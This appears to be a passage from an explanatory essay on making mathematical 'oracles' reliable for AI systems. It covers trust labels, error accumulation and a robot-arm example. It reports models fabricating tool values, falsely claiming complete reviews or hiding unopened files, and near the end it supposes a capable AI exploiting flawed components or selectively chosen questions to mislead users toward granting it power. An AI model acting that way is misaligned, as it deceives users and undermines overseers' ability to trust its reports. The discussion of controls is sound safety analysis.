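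When they had to open the report themselves, three GPT models left it unopened in 42–60% of runs. In 35 runs, GPT-5.2 saw a value that led to one answer option if truncated and another if rounded, and it chose the truncated one 26 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35 such runs. To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run in two ways. Its accuracy was 71.2% with the report in view and 61.8% when it had to open the report. An instruction to round correctly didn't help. But when the instructions named the report as the authoritative source, models that had seen the right value answered correctly about 99% of the time.

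Models also override correct results from tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model asked to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18 because its own reasoning had led to that number. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports a milder version, in which models recalculate correct program output by hand.

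The opposite mistake, trusting a wrong result, is at least as serious. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly changed the numbers that a code-running tool returned for 300 arithmetic problems. On average, 14 models passed on the wrong number in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases where they could solve the problem without the tool. For two Qwen models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten of the runs that ended in the wrong number. Across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the replies that passed on false content included a warning to the user.

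These results are compatible, because a model can rely on tools too little on one problem and too much on another. Neither result shows how often this causes harm in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues counted errors by fairly small open models, and Yang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the tool, whereas real code tools rarely get additions wrong.

Models may report values that no tool returned. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally claimed to have used a tool it had never called. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model calls a tool but gets nothing usable back. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a value, passed on a meaningless one or gave a false reason for refusing in 14.1% of 688 cases. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the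 time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. An oracle should therefore return "no answer" as an explicit status rather than an empty field.

### True theorems in the wrong place

A calling model can quote a theorem correctly and still use it where its conditions fail. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) found that the words "right triangle" often led models to apply Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle with no right angle. The same thing happens in advanced work. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audited only eight proofs, but every one relied on at least one unsupported premise. One proof cited a real theorem for the "untwisted" case of a problem, although the question was about the twisted case. An automatic search for unsupported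 premises failed to flag four of the eight proofs. Checking the conditions of every named theorem would have caught three of those four.

Models can learn to check whether a lemma applies. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to judge separately whether a lemma's conditions hold and whether its conclusion is useful. They then altered mathematical statements so that a lemma no longer applied. The models detected this in 24–89% of cases before training and 47–91% afterwards. A model could score 100% on this test by rejecting every lemma, but the trained models also got better at judging ordinary lemmas.

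When the team left out training examples with broken conditions, one model got much better on ordinary lemmas, but its score on the altered statements fell from 72% to 19%. A model that has seen only suitable lemmas apparently learns to judge whether a lemma is relevant without checking its conditions.

### The record that travels with an answer

An oracle can make these mistakes easier to catch by attaching a record to each answer. Suppose Lean's kernel and nanoda have both accepted a proof of the result about the arm's equation. The record could look like this:

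| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | If 1.8 ≤ a ≤ 2.2 and 3.6 ≤ b ≤ 4.4, every solution of s³ + (a + b)s² + ab·s + 20 = 0 has a negative real part |
| Conditions for using it | The arm follows the simplified model, the gain is 20, and there is no delay |
| Kind of evidence | Formally proved |
| Error bound | None for a proof; a randomised test would have a number here, such as 2⁻²⁰ |
| Trusted base | Two kernels, three standard axioms, the hardware, and the person who compared the statement with the question |
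| Software versions | Lean 4.36.0, the versions of Mathlib and nanoda, and a digital fingerprint of the exported proof |
| Not checked | Whether a, b and the delay describe the real arm |

The versions show which answers to recheck after a kernel fix. The last row is there because a check of one thing can easily be mistaken for a check of another. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that could not judge whether a set of recorded times and places was physically possible, then declared the times verified.

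An ordinary program should copy the exact statement, conditions and label from the record into the reply, where the calling model can explain them but not edit them. Showing the record to the model isn't enough, because the model may disregard it. When Yang and colleagues added reliability labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels, the models adopted the false content in 74.9% of cases with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low", compared with 75.4% with no label. If the system acts on the answer, the same program can block the action when the label is too weak.

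### Six labels and the weakest input

The kind of evidence needs a short scale that people can remember:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Formally proved | A kernel accepted a proof of the exact statement, using only permitted axioms |
| Certified | A simple checker confirmed the answer from a certificate or guaranteed bounds |
| Probabilistically checked | The answer passed a randomised test with a stated bound on the chance of missing an error |
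| Supported by agreement | Separate calculations or graders agreed, but there is no guarantee |
| Unchecked | The oracle returned an answer without testing it |
| No answer | The oracle declined, ran out of time or could not complete a required check |

The order of the labels is only a rough guide to how much to trust a result. A randomised test that misses one error in a trillion may deserve more trust than a proof accepted by one outdated kernel, so the label should always appear with the error bound and the trusted base.

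A conclusion gets no stronger label than its weakest necessary input. An input is necessary if the conclusion would lose its support without it. The step that combines the inputs counts as an input too, so a conclusion from two formally proved results is unchecked if a language model combined them and nothing checked that step. If two complete arguments lead to the same conclusion, the conclusion can take the stronger argument's label.

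A calling model must not raise a result's label just because it judges the proof convincing. *AdvancedMathBench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62% of flawed advanced proofs, and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted about 27%.

Sarma and Hay proposed a less formal kind of label in 2017. They suggested asking computer algebra experts which algorithms have known weaknesses, then using the answers to give each result a rough degree of confidence. In a proof that combined a proof assistant with computer algebra, a program could flag every step that relied on computer algebra and assign it a degree of uncertainty. They compared this to ordinary software testing, which is simple in theory but very useful in practice.

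Sarma and Hay's labels depend on which algorithm produced an answer, while the scale above depends on how somebody checked it. Expert opinion is most useful for answers that nobody has checked, because it shows which to check first. They also suggested trusting a result less if the algebra came early in the calculation. An early error can affect more later steps, but an error in the last step makes the final answer just as wrong.

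*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies stricter trust labels to a system that compares patents with products. A machine learning component scores how well each part of a patent claim matches the product's documentation. Lean then combines the scores and produces a certificate. The paper marks both the machine learning component and the Lean prover as untrusted, since the kernel checks whatever the prover's tactics produce. The system also rejects any certificate that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

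Koomullil also labels which of the paper's results Lean has checked and which are informal sketches. In the paper's version of the weakest-input rule, the strength of each part of a claim is the minimum of its own score and the strengths of the parts it depends on. If one part scores 0.45, no part that depends on it can have a strength above 0.45. Koomullil's table lists the theorem about this rule as a sketch.

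The certificate guarantees the arithmetic on the scores but not the scores themselves. If the machine learning component wrongly gives a memory chip a score of 0.8, the certificate will still be valid. Under the weakest-input rule, a conclusion that the chip infringes the patent would still count as unchecked, even if Lean had combined the numbers correctly. Koomullil tested the system on an invented patent claim, so nobody knows yet how often the scores would mislead a lawyer.

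### How errors build up

The weakest input sets an upper limit on how much to trust a conclusion, but the conclusion can be much less reliable than that. Suppose a design program needs n answers, and each is wrong with probability p. If the failures are independent, all n answers are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 answers are each 99.9% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. To bring that chance down to 1%, each answer may fail only about once in 100,000 times.

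For the same risk per call, at least one failure is less likely when the calls share a cause of failure. Suppose the only possible fault is a bug in a library that all 1,000 calls use, and the chance of that bug is 0.1%. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1%, but a failure makes all 1,000 answers wrong. If half of each call's risk comes from the shared bug and half from independent faults, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

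A builder who doesn't know how the failures are related can still use n × p as an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure. For 1,000 calls that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the limit is 1%. If p is 0.1% instead, the limit is 100%, which is useless because no probability can be higher than that.

The two kinds of fault also need different tests. Recalculating ten of the 1,000 answers with other software would expose a bug that had made them all wrong, but it would find a single isolated error only 1% of the time. To find isolated errors, the program has to check every answer or test the finished design as a whole.

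Later steps rarely repair earlier mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave six models two tools and tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. The models got more than 98% right when the tools returned correct results, but 20–26% when both tools returned false ones.

### One request from question to answer

The system needs the cost of a mistake to decide which checks to run for the robot arm. Suppose an unstable arm would destroy itself, losing €40,000, and a specialist would charge €400 to do the analysis instead. The system should then answer only if the chance of a wrong answer is below 1%, by the earlier rule for declining.

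1. **Fix the question.** The system asks how far the constants may vary, and the engineer says 10%. It shows the engineer the equation and its assumptions in plain language.
2. **Look for an easy "no".** At the listed values, the solutions are about −5.2 and −0.4 ± 1.9i, so all have negative real parts. If one had not, the system could have checked that case and stopped.
3. **Check the whole range.** The product (a + b) × ab grows with both constants, so it is smallest at a = 1.8 and b = 3.6. There it is 34.992, which is more than 20. This earns the label "certified", and a Lean proof would raise it to "formally proved".
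4. **Find the weakest input.** A language model read the constants from a data sheet, and nobody has mentioned the delay. The claim about the equation is proved, but the claim about the arm is still unchecked.

If there is a 5% chance that the delay makes the arm unstable, the expected loss is €2,000, so a €200 measurement is well worth it. If another kernel removes a one-in-a-million risk of a bad proof, it saves 4 cents on average, so the next check should be of the physical arm.

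The engineer confirms the constants and measures a delay of 0.05 seconds. The delay breaks a condition of the proved result, so the oracle must answer a new question. It uses interval arithmetic and finds that even with the lowest constants, the arm in the model stays stable for delays up to about 0.147 seconds. The system can now reply: "In the simplified model, the arm is stable at a gain of 20, with constants within 10% of the listed values and a delay of up to 0.1 seconds." It labels the mathematics "certified" and lists the engineer's measurements separately.

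If nobody can measure the delay, the system should return "no answer" for the arm, though it can still report what it proved about the equation. If the constants may be 30% off, the answer is "no", because the product can fall to about 16.5. If people work within reach of the arm, the system should not release it for use based on a calculation alone. Somebody should first test the arm at low power with nobody nearby.

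Some models already decline when they should. One disaster-relief task in *AgentAbstain* lacked a tool for confirming that supplies were available. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out and offered the user three ways to proceed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue.

### Flaws as openings for a more capable system

The problems discussed so far come from honest mistakes by the calling model. Sarma and Hay were mainly concerned about a system much more capable than its user. They built on a warning by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that such a system could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments most likely to persuade that person to give it more power.

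Sarma and Hay added that an AI system could exploit a flaw in one of its components. A faulty computer algebra program may be harmless to a physicist who knows its limits, but a more capable system could learn which inputs produce wrong answers and use those answers to support a plan that the user can't check. A robust oracle would remove some of these opportunities. Sarma and Hay called their argument highly schematic and presented robust oracles as a supplement to other controls.

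A system can exploit such a flaw without bad intentions. Suppose it is looking for the lightest safe bracket and tries 1,000 designs that are all slightly too weak. If the oracle wrongly approves even one of them, the system will choose that bracket, because it is lighter than any that is strong enough. The final design therefore needs a second check by a different method.

One control Sarma and Hay list is to restrict an oracle's answers to "yes" or "no", which leaves less room for manipulation. A builder can make a bare "yes" checkable by having the oracle send a certificate to a checking program. The program passes only the verdict to the user, who never reads anything the oracle wrote.

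The main objection to Sarma and Hay's argument is that a correct answer can still mislead. To get the engineer to approve the arm, a system could ask the oracle only about the equation that omits delay, then truthfully report a formal proof of stability. It could also ask twenty questions and show the engineer only the three with favourable answers. No improvement to the oracle's mathematics would prevent either.

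Misleading omissions are already common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, including a set of mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of the runs, the model did not open every file. About half of these incomplete reviews falsely claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% didn't mention the unopened files. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the unopened files in 66%, so a test for false statements alone would have made it look unusually honest. The study doesn't show that any model meant to deceive, but a user who relies on such a review is misled whether or not the model intended it.

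The objection shows that a robust oracle is not enough, but the oracle still helps against a misleading system. If the system can't obtain false answers, it has to mislead through its choice of questions, and the oracle can log those. The log should include every question and its result, even when the result is unfavourable or "no answer", and the calling model must not be able to edit it. For the arm, the engineer could also write a list of required questions in advance, covering delay, worn parts and the motor's maximum force. The engineer could then see if the system skipped one, but the system could still omit a danger that the engineer hadn't thought to list.
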